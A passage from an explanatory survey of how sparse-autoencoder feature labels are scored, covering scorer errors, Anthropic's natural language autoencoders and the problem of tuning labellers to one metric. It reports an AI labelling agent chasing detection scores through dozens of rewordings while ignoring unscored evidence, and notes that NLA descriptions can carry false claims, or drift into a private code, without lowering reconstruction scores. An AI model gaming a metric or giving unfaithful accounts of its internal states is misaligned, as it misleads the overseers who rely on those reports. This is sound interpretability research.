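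But a ceiling can't explain why the experts scored so low. One feature fires on "so" in "so far", and Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's label also covered "thus far" and "to date", so it fits every passage that Delphi's label fits, yet it scored 59%. The longer label could lose points on passages where "thus far" or "to date" appears without activating the feature, but few random passages contain either phrase. The most likely explanation is that the scorer, Claude Haiku 4.5, applied the longer label badly.

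The expert described another feature as anticipating a next token related to applications. This label scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the inputs scored 85.5%. If the expert was right, the better explanation got the lower score, because a statement about the next token is hard to use for sorting passages.

The low scores are therefore better evidence of a fault in the test than of a limit in the features. They also don't establish that the experts' labels were better. Parkhamchuk and Payne judged the labels by their own criteria, and a separate test on new inputs would have helped. Paulo and colleagues and Choi and colleagues found smaller gaps between people and models. In both studies, people worked from the same kind of examples as the explainer, and in Choi and colleagues' study they could also tune their labels to the score. The SPAR experts, by contrast, tried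 to cover weak activations and effects on the output, which detection and fuzzing don't reward.

### Natural language autoencoders

Researchers at Anthropic took a different approach in 2026 with *natural language autoencoders* (NLAs), which put a model's internal vector into words. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model. The first, the *verbalizer*, receives the vector where a word would normally enter and writes a short description. The second, the *reconstructor*, reads only the description and tries to produce the original vector. The two train together, and the verbalizer's reward is higher the closer the reconstruction h′ comes to the original h. The usual measure of success is

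fraction of variance explained = 1 − average ‖h − h′‖² / average ‖h − m‖²

where m is the average vector. Always guessing m would score 0 and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. NLAs for three Claude models score about 0.6 to 0.8. A penalty during training keeps the descriptions close to ordinary English, because the reconstruction goal alone would allow a private code.

One way to label an SAE feature is to put its direction into the verbalizer. Neuronpedia offers such labels, but they are speculative because the verbalizer was trained on whole vectors, which combine many features. Another way is to run the feature's activating texts through the model, verbalize the resulting vectors, and have an explainer summarize the descriptions. These descriptions contain a lot besides the feature. *Some observations about NLA explanations* found that almost all descriptions for a Gemma model follow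 a fixed three-part format, starting with the kind of document and its subject. About 80% of the descriptions for chat sessions begin with the word "Structured".

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests the wrong thing. For example, a description might first link a state to apologetic words such as "sorry" and then add that the model has decided to break bad news gently. If the first half is enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector, the second half could be false or missing without lowering the score. Even if the second half does affect the reconstruction, it raises the score by moving the vector in the right direction, which a false statement can also do.

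Anthropic's experiments partly support this. Its researchers removed single claims about the input text from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims did more damage than removing false ones, so accuracy about the text earns some reward. But removing false claims on a related subject did more damage than removing false claims on an unrelated one, and the rate of invented details didn't fall during training. The experiment didn't cover claims about what the model was thinking or deciding.

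The strongest opposing evidence comes from editing descriptions. When the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in descriptions of a planned rhyme and steered the model with the difference between the original and edited reconstructions, it ended its line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits identify states with real effects, but point out that this evidence came from the steering, not the reconstruction score. Feature labels from verbalizers therefore need the same tests as labels from other explainers. A description of when a feature fires still needs testing on new inputs, and a description of what the feature does needs testing by intervention.

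### Tuning to one score

A label writer that learns from a score will also learn to neglect what the score doesn't measure. The SPAR agent had a steering tool for features that are best described by their effects, but rarely used it because the results didn't raise detection or fuzzing scores. In one run it formed a hypothesis, tested it in five rounds, and then reworded the label 45 times for a gain of 2%. Parkhamchuk and Payne also wrote a simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label, and this script outscored both Delphi and the agent.

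*SAEExplainer* measured the trade-off by changing how many labels compete for each feature during training. Going from two labels to ten raised generative accuracy, which is close to what the training rewards, but steadily lowered the score on the output test. With more labels to choose from, the winning label is more likely to name a very effective trigger and leave out the broader meaning.

A reported gain is stronger evidence when the test is further from the training signal. *SAEExplainer* has the best evidence of these methods, since its labels also did well with human raters and, on most layers, in the output test. Han and colleagues tested on unseen corpus texts, where the gain was much smaller than on sentences written from the label. Choi and colleagues changed the simulator but kept the emphasis on strong activations. They warn that a trained simulator may learn to rely on patterns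 in labels that mean nothing to people. The SPAR agent was scored on the same three tests it could consult while working.

The tests also miss different errors. Generative accuracy starts from the label, so it can expose a label that is too broad but not one that is too narrow. If a feature fires on "buffer", "buff" and "Buffy", the label "the word buffer" could score 100%. Simulation on strongly activating texts is more likely to show that this label is too narrow, but it usually misses labels that are too broad. An explainer trained on either score needs the other as a check, along with a sample of weaker activations.
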